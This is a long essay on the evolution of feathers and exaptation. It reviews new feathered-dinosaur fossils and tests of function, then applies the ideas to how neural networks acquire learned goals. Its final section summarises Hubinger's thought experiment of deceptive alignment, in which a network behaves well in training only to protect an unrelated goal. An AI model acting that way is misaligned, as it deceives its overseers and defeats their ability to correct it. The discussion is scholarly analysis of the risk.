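In 2026 Xu described *Changzhousaurus*, a small dinosaur from the Early Cretaceous of Liaoning. The only specimen is a nearly complete skeleton, about 34 cm long, of an animal that was not fully grown. Xu thinks it was most likely an early member of the deinonychosaurs, the group that contains the dromaeosaurs and troodontids, though it also shares features with anchiornithines and birds.

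Its longest wing feathers were about 120 mm long, or 3.2 times the length of its upper arm bone. The ratio is about 2.4 for *Microraptor* and *Caihong*, and 1.2 for *Caudipteryx*. By this measure it had the largest feathered wings of any known pennaraptoran outside the bird line, even though its arm bones were fairly short. It also had feathers up to 60 mm long on its feet, and about 16 tail feathers some 200 mm long, four times the length of its thigh bone. Xu compares the tail fan to a peacock's.

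The animal's wings suggest that it could fly, but their feathers were slender and lacked stout shafts, which suggests that it could not. The first toe was small and high on the foot, and the toe bones just behind the claws were short, so the feet seem better suited to the ground than to branches. Xu, taking an evolutionary approach, concludes that the animal could fly and that its ancestors lived in trees, but that its lineage had begun to return to the ground. He considers it implausible that the foot and tail feathers served only as signals.

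*Changzhousaurus* had large wings on short arms, so palaeontologists cannot assume that a short-armed dinosaur known only from bones had small wings. This weakens any argument that the ancestors of *Caudipteryx* could not have flown because early oviraptorosaurs had short arms. It does not change the estimates for *Caudipteryx* itself, because its wing feathers are preserved.

The case for flight in *Changzhousaurus* is much weaker. Xu's argument is qualitative, and he has not yet published lift calculations or an analysis of the animal's place in the family tree. The fossil does not show the barbules, and he could not measure the vanes precisely, so he identifies the feathers as vaned from their general appearance. A wing of long, flexible feathers might have been more useful for display than for lift.

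### *Norellraptor*

*Norellraptor*, another small four-winged dinosaur, comes from the same rock formation. Xuri Wang and colleagues described it in *Nature Communications* in 2026. It was a microraptorine, part of the dromaeosaur subgroup that includes *Microraptor*. According to Live Science's *Remarkably preserved feathered dinosaur discovered in China reveals new secrets*, it was 57 cm long and died at age three. Cockerill (2026), in *Discovery of Exquisite Feathered Dinosaur in China Could Rewrite The Evolution*, reports that its feathers are less well preserved than its bones, but that its arms and tail seem to have had feathers of a kind associated with flight.

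Wang and colleagues think that *Norellraptor* could probably fly, but that its lineage evolved flight separately from birds. In their reconstruction, features connected with flight appeared in a consistently different order along the line to microraptorines than along the line to birds. They also found from bone growth that the forearm seems to have stopped growing early in life, the opposite of what happens in living birds that fly. They infer that natural selection shaped the two kinds of wing independently.

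Both arguments are consistent with two separate origins of flight, but neither rules out a single origin. If the common ancestor of microraptorines and birds could glide or flutter weakly, with few special features for it, its descendants could have improved in different ways, adding features in different orders and changing the growth of their arms, without either line having started from an animal confined to the ground. Wang and colleagues also say only that the bone tissue "might indicate" an unusual pattern of growth, and Cockerill notes that the fossil it comes from cannot overturn the history of flight by itself.

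It is also unclear whether microraptorines could fly under power or only glide. *Microraptor reveals specialized gliding capabilities in multiwinged early paravians* (2026) treats gliding and powered flight as competing hypotheses for *Microraptor* and emphasises its ability to glide. The Field Museum's *New species of dinosaur, a cousin of Velociraptor* (2026) describes a related animal, *Jian*, as a probable glider. If microraptorines only glided, powered flight may have evolved once, in birds. But even a gliding ancestor would make the vanes of its flightless descendants leftovers from use in the air.

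### A modern outline without the modern structure

Another find reported in 2026 is part of a single feather, without a skeleton, in a piece of amber from northern Myanmar. The feather is about 99 million years old. An anonymous amateur collector donated the amber to the Biology Museum of East China Normal University in 2016 (catalogue number ECNU A0033). In *The Longest 3D-preserved Plumage Reveals Stepwise Pennaceous Feather Evolution*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Zhang, Tang and colleagues report that the preserved part is more than 105 mm long, making it the longest known feather in amber.

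From a distance, the fossil feather would look like a modern one, with a shaft and a symmetric vane of closely packed barbs. But its barbules have no hooklets, so air could have passed between the barbs. The shaft of a modern flight feather is a closed tube with a spongy filling, while the fossil's shaft has only the upper wall, which forms an open channel.

The researchers simulated the feather in an airstream, calculating the air pressure on it and then how far that pressure would bend it. IBTimes UK's *99-Million-Year-Old Feather Trapped in Amber Challenges Scientists' Understanding of Flight Evolution* reports that the open shaft bent much more than a solid cylindrical one. The simulation did not account for how the bending would change the airflow, so it is accurate when the bending is slight and less so when it is large. A solid cylinder is also not quite the right comparison, since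 modern shafts are not solid.

The general result is still believable because open tubes are weak, especially when twisted. A closed, thin-walled circular tube resists twisting about 6 × (radius ÷ wall thickness)² times as strongly as the half-circle left after removing one side, or 150 times as strongly if the radius is five times the wall thickness. Air pushing unevenly on a vane tends to twist it, so a feather like this would have been a poor flight feather. *Medulla-Free Barb Rami Highlight the Morphological Diversity of Early Feathers* describes a similar weakness in the barbs of eight other feathers in Burmese amber. These barbs lack the usual spongy core, and simulations indicate that modern barbs are more stable in most airflows.

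Zhang and colleagues interpret ECNU A0033 as a transitional stage, in which the length, branching and outline of the feather evolved before the features that flight requires. They suggest that flight may not have been the main reason vaned feathers branched as they do. Their interpretation agrees with Prum's order of stages, in which the hooked barbule comes after the shaft. It also fits the fossils of *Caudipteryx*, which show no hooklets, and the proposal that *Anchiornis* had open vanes.

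The main problem is that the feather's owner is uncertain. The feather was found without bones and has been identified only by its structure, which best fits a pennaraptoran outside the bird line. It is also about 60 million years younger than the oldest known vaned feathers, and birds had been flying for a long time by then. Its owner's lineage could have kept the early structure, as *Sinosauropteryx* kept its filaments. Or the lineage could have lost flight and then the hooklets, as ostriches did, whose soft plumes have barbules that do not hook together.

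The feather may even have belonged to an animal that could fly. Some other tail feathers in Burmese amber, of a type known from early birds, also have a thin shaft that is open underneath, but they have working hooklets near the tip. These long feathers seem to have been ornaments, so an open shaft alone doesn't show that a feather represents an early stage or came from a flightless animal. ECNU A0033 is good evidence that a feather could have a modern outline without being suited to flight, but much weaker evidence about whether the outline or the suitability for flight came first.

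### One origin with many losses, or several origins

Two histories fit most of these fossils. In one, flight evolved late and more than once, at least in birds and microraptorines, and *Caudipteryx* and *Anchiornis* had no flying ancestors. In the other, flight evolved once, early, and several lines later lost it. Xu mentions both as possible explanations for the scattered distribution of flight features among early pennaraptorans.

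The counting method used earlier for filaments can also be used to compare these histories. The comparison covers six groups: oviraptorosaurs, microraptorines, the other dromaeosaurs, troodontids, anchiornithines and birds. It assumes that anchiornithines are the closest relatives of birds, and that troodontids are the closest relatives of the dromaeosaurs, including microraptorines. The table shows how much less a loss of flight must count than a gain before a single early origin becomes the simpler history.

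| Which animals flew | Separate origins | Single origin in the first paravian | Single origin in the first pennaraptoran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microraptorines and birds | 2 gains | 3 losses; simpler if a loss costs less than ⅓ of a gain | 4 losses; simpler if a loss costs less than ¼ of a gain |
| The same, and anchiornithines | 2 gains | 2 losses; less than ½ | 3 losses; less than ⅓ |
| Birds only | 1 gain | Not needed | Not needed |

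Living birds lose flight easily. Rails, a family of mostly ground-living birds, have lost it many times after reaching islands without predators, but powered flight has evolved only a few times in the history of vertebrates. A loss might well count for less than a quarter as much as a gain when comparing explanations. If flight were as easy to gain as to lose, separate origins would be the simpler explanation in every case.

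The comparison with all vertebrates is misleading, though, because early paravians were already close to flying. Estimates of wing area and lift across the paravian family tree put many ancestral paravians near the thresholds for powered flight, and put microraptorines, early birds and the unenlagiines, another group of dromaeosaur-like dinosaurs, at or above them. A small, light animal with large wings might have needed only one more change to fly. Flight would then have been easy to evolve in this part of the tree, which favours separate origins.

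The last column of the table matters most for working out what vanes were first used for. If only the paravians descended from a flying ancestor, *Anchiornis* would be secondarily flightless, but *Caudipteryx* would still be evidence that vanes came before flight. If all pennaraptorans descended from a flying ancestor, *Caudipteryx* would no longer be evidence for this. That history requires the most evolutionary changes of any in the table, and its main direct support is the number of primary feathers on *Caudipteryx*.

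Another skeleton with small wings would not necessarily help, because an animal that has lost flight can look very much like one that never had it. Some anatomical clues fail for this reason. Living flyers cannot fly without a fold of skin in front of the elbow that forms the leading edge of the wing. *Basal paravian functional anatomy illuminated by high-detail body outline* reports this fold in *Anchiornis*, but *Caudipteryx* had one too, and the fold seems to have first evolved in theropods for reasons unrelated to flight. Some living flightless birds also have much the same muscles in the fold as their flying relatives.

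The most decisive find would be a dinosaur with true vaned feathers from a line that split off before the common ancestor of pennaraptorans. Unless flight evolved before that split, its ancestors could not have flown. *Ornithomimus* once seemed to be such a dinosaur.

A series of early oviraptorosaurs could also settle the question by showing the direction of change. If the ancestors of *Caudipteryx* flew, the oldest members of its group should have had larger wings, more asymmetric vanes and hooked barbules, and later members should have lost these features. Otherwise, the oldest members should have had wings no larger than those of *Caudipteryx*. The fossils would have to come from the roughly 25 million years between the estimated age of the first pennaraptorans and the oldest vaned feathers found so far.

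## How far a succession of functions can be established

Fossils preserve the shape of a feather, its place on the body and sometimes its pigment, but not what the animal did with it, so any function attributed to an early feather is an inference. Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, distinguish two things that biologists call a function. The causal-role function of a part is what it does, or can do, in a working body. Its selected effect is what it did for the animal's ancestors that led natural selection to favour it. Anatomists can measure a causal role by experiment, but identifying a selected effect means making a claim about history.

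Several steps separate the two, as the wing of *Caudipteryx* shows:

1. **Form.** The wings were short and had symmetric vanes. Palaeontologists can measure this on the fossil.
2. **Capacity.** Wings of this size produce little lift at a run, and a model of them startles grasshoppers. Researchers can test this with robots and calculations.
3. **Use.** The animal may have spread its wings at prey, rivals or mates, or over its eggs. Fossils rarely record behaviour, although some relatives of *Caudipteryx* died on their nests.
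4. **Selection.** Animals with slightly larger wings left more young because of one or more of these uses.

Most experiments on early feathers show only what the feathers could do. Amundson and Lauder think it "virtually impossible" to identify past selection on a particular structure. Biologists can still rule out some histories by checking four things: the order of events on the family tree, how well the feature performed, how closely its design fits the proposed use, and what living animals do with similar features.

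### Order on the family tree

In 1988 the spider specialist Jonathan Coddington defined an adaptation as a newly evolved function that natural selection promoted, so the feature and its function should appear at the same point on the family tree. If the feature appears on an earlier branch, selection for that function cannot explain its origin. *Use of phylogenetic analysis to distinguish adaptation from exaptation* (2002) makes the same argument and adds that such claims are falsifiable because a feature can appear before, with or after a function.

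The firmest result of this test is that filaments are older than flight, but the order alone doesn't favour warmth over display or touch.

The test also requires researchers to place the function on the tree. Function leaves no direct trace, so they usually infer flight from wing size, the skeleton and asymmetric vanes. Anyone who treats asymmetric vanes as a sign of flight cannot then use the tree to find out whether the vanes or flight came first. Szalay (2000), in *Function and Adaptation in Paleontology and Phylogenetics*, argues that family trees and studies of function are both inferences from incomplete evidence, so neither should automatically overrule the other.

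### Performance

Lauder, Leroi and Rose (1993), in *Adaptations and History*, describe a method that biologists built on definitions like Coddington's. Biologists first find where on the evolutionary tree the environment or way of life changed. They then work out which abilities would have helped after the change, identify the features that could have affected those abilities, and compare the old and new versions of each feature. The new version counts as an adaptation if it performs better and arose after the change.

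Some feather studies make the last of these comparisons. The model of *Coelophysis* compared bare skin with a coat, and the robot *Caudipteryx* displayed with and without wings. The wings of *Caudipteryx* were too weak to help it run up steep slopes, so selection probably did not favour them for that use.

Passing a test rules out much less than failing one, because selection can act on very small advantages. In a population of 10,000 breeding animals, selection outweighs chance once an advantage exceeds roughly 1 in 20,000. If a new variant raises the number of surviving young by 0.1% and chance does not eliminate it early, it will spread through the population in about (2 ÷ 0.001) × ln(20,000), or 20,000 generations. At three years per generation, that is 60,000 years, far less than the gaps between most feathered fossils. No trial with 30 grasshoppers could detect so small an advantage,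 so several uses may have been useful enough for selection to favor.

### Design

A feature's details may suit one use better than others, but usefulness alone does not show that the feature evolved for that use. Pievani and Serrelli (2011) give an example from primate teeth in *Exaptation in human evolution*. The boundary between the hard enamel and the softer dentine beneath it is scalloped. Daisuke Shimizu and Gabriele Macho used computer models to show that the scallops help to stop cracks and keep the two layers from sliding apart. If the scallops were an adaptation to hard food, they should be more pronounced in molars than in front teeth, and most pronounced in species that bite hard. The available data, though scanty, supported neither prediction. Shimizu and Macho suggested that the scallops are a useful by-product of the way tissue folds as a tooth grows.

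A filament that traps air need not have evolved for warmth. Filaments might even have begun as a by-product of some change in skin growth, with no use at first. If they did evolve for warmth, small animals and animals in cold places should have had denser coats, which researchers could check if they had enough fossils with preserved skin.

A feather's design is most informative about its function when a detail helps with one use and hinders the others, as with the long tail feathers of *Plumadraco*, which were a hindrance in flight. The design of the first vanes is less clear evidence, because a broad, flat, stiff surface at the end of the arm would have been useful for covering eggs, showing a pattern to a mate and startling an insect.

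### Living animals

Biologists can watch feathers in use only in living animals, whose value as evidence depends on how they are related to the fossil animal. Dinosaurs fall between crocodiles and birds on the family tree, so a trait that both living groups inherited from their common ancestor was probably present in early dinosaurs too. Crocodiles have no feathers, so this reasoning doesn't work for feather use. The only living relatives left to compare are birds, which all descend from animals that could fly.

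Other comparisons rest on analogy, a likeness without shared inheritance. Mammal hair shows that a coat of filaments can insulate, and roadrunners show that a predator can flush prey with its wings. *Conodonts*, a study of extinct animals whose skeletons survive mostly as scattered tooth-like pieces, warns that studies of function can become speculation when they rely entirely on analogy. Feathers are a better case, since those of dinosaurs and birds are homologous, at least among the theropods. But researchers still have to infer the behaviour of the first feathered animals by analogy.

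### How a feature can pass the tests and still mislead

Lauder's team doubted that even a good result on both the tree and the performance test could identify past selection. Lauder and colleagues described several ways in which the method could go wrong, and most of them apply to feathers:

- **Linked traits.** If the same genes affect two traits, selection on one can change the other. Varied melanosomes may have spread as a by-product of a faster metabolism. The new melanosomes would then appear at a suitable point on the tree and produce better signals, although selection had not favoured them for signalling.
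- **Several abilities.** A wider vane covers more eggs and also makes a larger display. Researchers who tested either ability would find an improvement, even if only the other had mattered.
- **Broad categories.** Lauder and colleagues point out that "arboreal" life includes climbing trunks, walking along branches, feeding in trees and carrying young. "Display" is just as broad, since it covers courtship, threats to rivals and startling prey. A test of one says little about the others.
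- **Performance and reproduction.** A gene that makes an animal sprint faster may also reduce its fertility. Selection could replace it with a gene for slower sprinting, and the method would then classify the slower sprint as a change for the worse.
- **The rest of the animal.** The value of a feature depends on the body and behaviour of its owner, which also evolve. A thick coat, for instance, is worth much more to an animal with a high metabolic rate.

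Lauder and colleagues still regard repeated evolution as strong evidence. If a feature arises many times, always in the same circumstances, linked genes are unlikely to have produced the pattern by coincidence. As far as we know, vaned feathers arose only once, so they can't provide this evidence. Filaments might, if pterosaurs, ornithischians and theropods evolved them separately.

### Whether "exaptation" is a useful label

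Some biologists avoid these difficulties by defining adaptation without reference to history. Reeve and Sherman proposed such a definition in 1993 and restated it in *Adaptations* (2001). They define an adaptation as the variant with the highest reproductive success among a specified set of variants in a given environment. To find out whether the asymmetric vane is an adaptation in falcons, a biologist would compare the reproductive success of falcons that have it with that of falcons that have some other vane, without considering what the feather did in the Jurassic.

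This definition suits research on living animals, because the comparison is possible in principle. It is less helpful for extinct ones, because we know neither the full set of variants nor how many young each one left. It also differs from the historical sense of adaptation, in which a trait can be an adaptation without being useful now. *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths, 1999) gives the example of the human appendix, which once housed bacteria that digested cellulose. Gould and Vrba had already suggested, as a compromise, calling every currently useful feature an "aptation", whatever its history.

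Another objection is that "exaptation" applies to every adaptation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1995 that every adaptation developed from some earlier structure with a different use or none. The biologist Greg Mayer makes a similar case in *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015). He points out that penguin flippers are wings with solid, flattened, knife-edged bones, and that each of these changes is an adaptation for swimming. He prefers the term "sequential adaptation", in which a leg becomes a wing and the wing becomes a flipper. If "exaptation" means only that a feature developed from an earlier one, he says, then all adaptations are exaptations.

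Darwin's usage was close to Mayer's. Pievani and Serrelli quote a passage from Darwin's book on orchids in which he imagines a man who builds a machine from old wheels, springs and pulleys, slightly altered. Darwin thought we could still say that the man had specially contrived the whole machine for its present purpose.

No complex organ is wholly new, as the objection says, but a structure can change without changing function. A beak can grow thicker over many generations while the birds keep cracking the same kind of seed. That is adaptation from an earlier structure without exaptation. A feather that insulated a running animal and later helped its descendants fly is an exaptation, because its function changed.

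The label "exaptation" becomes a testable claim when it names a feature, a role and an order. "The vane is an exaptation for flight" means that vanes existed before selection favoured them for flying. It would be false if the first animals with vanes already flew, and the nine primary feathers of *Caudipteryx* raise that possibility. "The vane is an adaptation for display" is much harder to establish because it requires knowing what the vane did before flight, which the exaptation claim does not. Naming the feature also limits how far back the argument has to go, since the ancestry of the skin cells that make feathers doesn't affect whether vanes came before flight.

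*The Evolution of Exaptation, and How Exaptation Survived Dennett's Criticism* (Pievani and Sanguettoli, 2020) cites a study that measured the potential for exaptation directly. In 2013 Aditya Barve and Andreas Wagner used a computer to sample random networks of chemical reactions, each able to sustain life on one source of carbon. These networks could typically sustain life on other sources as well, although the sampling had not required it. An ability can therefore exist before selection has favoured it, and researchers can sometimes count such abilities.

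Mayer's vocabulary can express the same claim about feathers, since a sequence of adaptations also has an order. The two vocabularies differ more when a feature began without any use. Mayer objects that "exaptation" wrongly suggests non-adaptive processes, while Gould and Vrba wanted biologists to consider such processes. Biologists have been slow to adopt the word. In *Exapting Exaptation*, Larson, Stephens and colleagues found that, relative to "adaptation", its use in evolutionary biology declined between 1997 and 2012. They would reserve the word for changes that involve foresight, such as the use of radar's microwave generator to heat food.

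### Replacing a function and adding one

Larson and colleagues also object that most traits are under several selective pressures at once, and that the importance of these pressures changes without a clear switch from one to another. This is a serious problem for the sequence "insulation, then display, then flight" if each stage is meant to replace the last. In living birds, down still insulates, and many species display with the wings they fly with.

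We can write selection on the length of a feather as a sum:

advantage of a longer feather = advantage through warmth + advantage through display + advantage through flight

Each term is the effect of length on an ability multiplied by that ability's effect on the number of surviving young. Suppose an extra centimetre raises this number by 3% through warmth and 1% through display. If warmth contributed 1% and display 3%, the total would still be 4%, and feathers would lengthen at the same rate. Fossils that record only the lengthening cannot show which case occurred.

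Suppose that the animals begin to glide, and the same centimetre brings a further 6% through flight. Flight then accounts for 60% of the advantage, although warmth and display contribute as much as before. This is addition, whereas in replacement the warmth and display terms would fall to zero. Flight becomes the main function in both cases.

Feathers on the same animal can also differ in function. A bird's large wing feathers do little to keep its body warm, but its down and body feathers do a great deal. If wing feathers evolved from insulating filaments, they largely lost that function, while the plumage as a whole kept it. *Anchiornis* already had this division, with vaned feathers on the wings and tufts elsewhere. "Insulation, then display, then flight" is therefore best read as the order in which uses may have become important, and different parts of the plumage may have followed it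 to different extents.

### Three steps from filament to flight

The table applies the tests to the three changes that the usual account requires.

| Step | What researchers observe | What they infer | Best rival explanation | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filament for warmth or signal | Filaments on theropods without wings; long filaments on *Yutyrannus*; a tail crest on *Sciurumimus*; pigment bands on *Sinosauropteryx* | Filaments held heat, carried a visible pattern, or both | The first sparse filaments sensed touch, or were a by-product of skin growth | Strong that filaments came before flight; weak on their first use |
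| Vane for display or hunting | Symmetric vanes on the hands and tail of *Caudipteryx*; tail bands; wings too small for flight; grasshoppers that flee from model wings | Selection favoured a larger, stiffer surface because other animals reacted to it | Vanes helped adults cover their eggs | Moderate that vanes came before flight; weak on the choice between uses |
| Vane for flight | Asymmetric vanes and large wings in *Microraptor* and *Archaeopteryx*; interlocking vanes in living flyers | Selection for use in the air changed the shape and structure of an existing vane | Vanes became asymmetric for steering or gliding, before powered flight | Strong that use in the air shaped flight feathers; moderate on which use in the air came first |

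The tree gives a clear order for the filament, but the other tests do not all support the same use. Warmth is the best explanation for a full coat, but it is a weaker explanation for the first sparse filaments, which may have had a different use or none.

The order is less certain for the vane, because the ancestors of *Caudipteryx* may have flown. If they did not, the evolutionary tree rules out flight as the first use, but display, hunting and brooding all remain possible. The less developed wing feathers of young animals are stronger evidence against hunting than against brooding or courtship. Fossils that showed how wings grew with age, or consistent differences between the sexes, could distinguish these uses better than another robot experiment.

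The evidence is best for flight, since biologists can measure what a flight feather does in air and see how vanes change in the many lineages of birds that have stopped flying. Lauder and colleagues value this kind of repeated evidence, although here it comes from losses of flight instead of origins. The evidence shows that flight maintains the asymmetric vane in living birds, but it doesn't establish that powered flight first produced it, because a gliding animal, or one that steered its leaps with its wings, would also have benefited from a vane that stayed stable in moving air.

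## What the feather case does and does not suggest about learned goals

The history of feathers suggests the hypothesis that a component of a neural network that now serves a learned goal may have formed because it improved the network's performance in some other role. A component is any part of the network that researchers can identify and disable, such as a group of weights that detects one feature of the input. Engineers usually measure performance during training with a loss, a number that rises as the network's outputs get worse and that gradient descent lowers.

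The hypothesis, like the claim that the vane is an exaptation for flight, becomes testable when it names a component, two roles and the order in which the component took them on. Suppose that the network that learned to solve mazes with green exits was first trained to describe pictures, and that it developed a green detector because this made its descriptions more accurate. During the later maze training, the weights that choose its moves came to rely on the detector, which then steered the network towards green. This history would be false if the detector first appeared during the maze training, or if the network formed a new detector for the mazes and stopped using the old one.

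Feathers show that a trait can change function under a process that favours whatever is useful now. Gradient descent is also such a process, but feathers are not evidence that this happens in networks.

### What would follow

If the hypothesis is right, a component's present role is weak evidence of why it formed. Suppose researchers disable the green detector (a test called ablation) and the network can no longer find exits. They have learned what the detector does now, which Amundson and Lauder would call its causal role, but the result would be the same whether it had formed for mazes or for descriptions. That a component once helped with descriptions is also weak evidence of what the network now pursues, just as filaments that once kept an animal warm are weak evidence of whether its descendants could fly.

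Each intermediate stage must also have lowered the loss, or at least not raised it much, under the training of its time. A very small network shows how this works. Suppose that its output is the product of two weights, *a* and *b*, that the correct output is 1, and that the loss is half the square of the error. At each step, gradient descent changes *a* as follows, and changes *b* in the same way with the letters swapped:

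change in *a* = learning rate × (1 − *a* × *b*) × *b*

If both weights are zero, neither changes, because each is useless without the other. This is the extreme case of Mivart's objection. Networks avoid it because they start with small random weights, so each part is slightly useful from the start. With both weights at 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, the product takes about 460 steps to reach half the correct value. If some other job has already raised *a* to 1 and keeps it there, *b* needs only about 70 steps. Gradient descent can therefore build on an existing part much faster than it can build two new ones together, which is a reason to expect co-option in networks. We can't tell from this example how often co-option happens in real networks, where many parts could do the same job.

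A component that has lost its use may also survive. Many training procedures shrink every weight slightly at each step, a practice called weight decay. If each step shrinks weights by one part in 100,000, a weight that no longer helps will take about 69,000 steps to fall to half its size. Some parts of a finished network may therefore do nothing, and a researcher who assumed that every part had a purpose would wrongly assign them one.

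Engineers who study only the finished network could also choose the wrong remedy. If the green detector came from training on descriptions, changing the maze training might stop the network from pursuing green, but it would not prevent the detector from forming. Deleting the detector could make the network's descriptions worse.

Earlier components might influence which goal a network learns. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Colour and shape work equally well in training, but when the colours are swapped, the network sorts by colour. Hubinger attributes this to colour being easier to learn. If existing components affect what is easy to learn, a network that already had good shape detectors might sort by shape instead.

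### The case for studying training history

The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the magazine The Gradient, that researchers who examine only finished networks risk telling just-so stories. For instance, they may find a neuron that responds to a grammatical property and assume that the network relies on it. Saphra draws other possible explanations from biology. A feature may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training. It may have depended on something that came earlier, as a complex eye depends on light-sensitive cells. Features may also compete, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on its eyes.

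Language models (networks that learn to predict text) provide some support for these possibilities. Early in training, they act much like simple tables of which words tend to follow which, and they pick up more complex linguistic patterns later. A component left over from the early period could look important in the finished network.

Saphra's best example comes from her own research. Her colleagues trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points and found that the results fell into clusters that handled new text differently. They suspected that a network could become trapped in one cluster, but one cluster might instead have contained slower networks that would later have joined the other. The team could not have told these explanations apart by looking only at the finished networks. When they examined several checkpoints, they found that the networks near the centre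 of each cluster had become more closely tied to it as training went on, although some others did move to the better cluster.

A model's training history can also support an explanation that researchers reached without it. Some researchers think language models group words by grammatical structure, but the same pattern could arise because words that often occur together are easier to predict from each other. Saphra is more confident in the grammatical explanation for some models because they learn local patterns first, then learn long-distance ones more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

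Saphra does not claim that history is always necessary. Researchers can establish from a finished network that a neuron responds to a certain property, and they need experiments to show causes, whatever the checkpoints suggest. Her opening example, the cuckoo, unintentionally illustrates this limit. Europeans once thought that a small bird was honoured to raise a cuckoo's chick, and she credits the study of evolution with correcting them. But anyone who counted the host's own chicks could have seen that the cuckoo was harming the host. History matters most when the question is about origins, or when several histories could produce the same finished network.

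### The case that the path hardly matters

The opposing view is that training is generally biased toward simple solutions and will reach one by almost any route. If so, a researcher could predict what a network will do without knowing the order in which its parts formed.

The best evidence for this view comes from Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They studied small networks that answer yes or no to a string of seven binary digits. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible strings and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 sets of answers to all 128 strings fit the training strings perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better on the test than guessing. The networks did much better than that when the correct answers followed a simple pattern.

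To find out why, the team set the weights at random 100 million times, without training, and recorded which sets of answers the networks gave. Each simple set, meaning one a computer can describe briefly, came up far more often than each complex one. Every extra bit of complexity roughly halved the probability of a particular set but doubled the number of sets with that complexity, so untrained networks produced simple and complex sets about equally often. A set chosen at random from all possible sets would almost always be complex.

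Mingard and colleagues then predicted the result of training with a formula that contains nothing about the path:

probability of ending at complexity *K* ∝ probability of *K* before training × (1 − error rate)^(number of training examples)

The error rate is the lowest among sets of answers at that complexity. A set that is wrong on 10% of strings has only about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples, so the data quickly eliminate it. The predictions matched the main trends in 1,000 training runs. When the team drew the starting weights from a much wider range, the preference for simplicity weakened, and the trained networks did worse on simple patterns.

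Applied to goals, the argument is that a network should learn the simplest goal that fits its training, and the components it learned earlier are only scaffolding. Grokking gives this some support. In grokking, a network trained on an arithmetic problem gets the training examples right but fails on new ones for a long time, then learns the exact method. Hubinger treats this as a sign that what happened earlier in training did not matter much.

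But Mingard and colleagues studied small networks and simple image classifiers, and they say that gradient descent may add its own preferences and that models like GPT-4 probably depend on much more than simplicity. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) write in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* that such preferences, known as inductive biases, "remain poorly understood". Nobody yet knows how to measure the simplicity of a goal in a large network well enough to predict which goal the network will learn. The formula also predicts only a network's answers, and two networks can give the same answers with different internal parts.

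### Same result, different question

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as how much a network's behaviour depends on the details of its training. As evidence of high path dependence, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that received the same further training and performed about equally well on it, but sometimes handled new kinds of text very differently. Hubinger nevertheless leaned slightly towards low path dependence, while considering both possible. Commenters on the joint post suggested that the degree of path dependence varies from one training process to another.

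Path dependence, where repeated runs end differently, is easy to confuse with change of function, where early components take on new roles. A system can show both, either one alone, or neither.

| | Early components take on new roles | Later components replace early ones |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs end alike** | History explains where the parts came from, but nobody needs it to predict behaviour | A general preference for simple solutions may explain the result, and early checkpoints are a poor guide |
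| **Runs end differently** | A small early difference could change the final goal | The difference arises late, so early checkpoints are again a poor guide |

Rails illustrate the top left cell. Many island species have lost flight and look much alike, so a biologist could predict the general result, but each one's small wings are still reduced flight wings. The evidence for a general preference for simplicity mainly concerns whether runs end alike, so it does little to weaken the hypothesis about components. The two cells on the right are a more serious problem for that hypothesis. Hebbar and Hubinger raise the possibility that an efficient, general-purpose mechanism forms late in training and erases much of what formed earlier. The finished network's goal would then have few precursors among the early components.

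Hubinger's account of how a network might come to pursue a coin in a video game combines reuse and replacement:

1. The network learns rough rules that work in training, such as moving to the right because the coin is always there.
2. It also learns facts about the game, including what coins are, because this knowledge helps it to plan.
3. Engineers vary the game, so the rough rules start to fail.
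4. A new mechanism forms that uses the network's knowledge of coins to choose its moves. It lowers the loss, and the old rules gradually fade.

The knowledge of coins would be a precursor under this hypothesis, since it first served planning and later became the network's goal. The old rules would not be precursors, because they disappear. Hubinger uses the same framework to argue that a network could end up with an unrelated goal and behave well in training only to protect that goal, which is called deceptive alignment. Which outcome occurs depends partly on whether the network's rules become accurate before it learns how its own training works. The account is a thought experiment, but it implies that the coin concept should exist before any part of the network uses it to choose moves. Researchers could look for that order in checkpoints.

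### The case against comparing training to evolution

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks that evolution is a poor guide to AI training. He mainly disputes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans came to want things such as ice cream. Yudkowsky concludes that training an AI for one outcome will likewise leave it wanting something else.

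Pope replies in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that evolution and gradient descent act at different levels. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up the brain and its reward system. A person's preferences then form in the brain during their lifetime, in response to experience. The genome therefore corresponds to an AI's training code, and the connections in the brain correspond to its weights, which gradient descent adjusts directly. On this view, ancient and modern humans are separate systems that learned from different experiences, rather than one trained system in two settings, so it is no surprise that they want different things.

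Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, applies the same reasoning to the forecast that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of the methods that keep AI safe. He estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Most of that learning used to be lost when a person died, and human abilities took off when culture began to preserve it. AI developers don't train systems in a way that loses most of the learning, so he thinks the human case gives them no reason to expect a similar leap. He adds that once we understand a mechanism and know that AI training lacks it, we should stop citing evolution altogether.

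Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, renewed the criticism in response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that evolution can shape behaviour only coarsely, through genes, while gradient descent has fine control over every weight. They consider human learning a better comparison, and fairly predictable. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks charging interest is immoral will probably think so too.

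*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that the standard in Pope's second essay would rule out most arguments from comparison, because a known mechanism seldom carries over exactly from one case to another. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist accepts that gradient descent and natural selection differ but denies that the differences affect the lesson.

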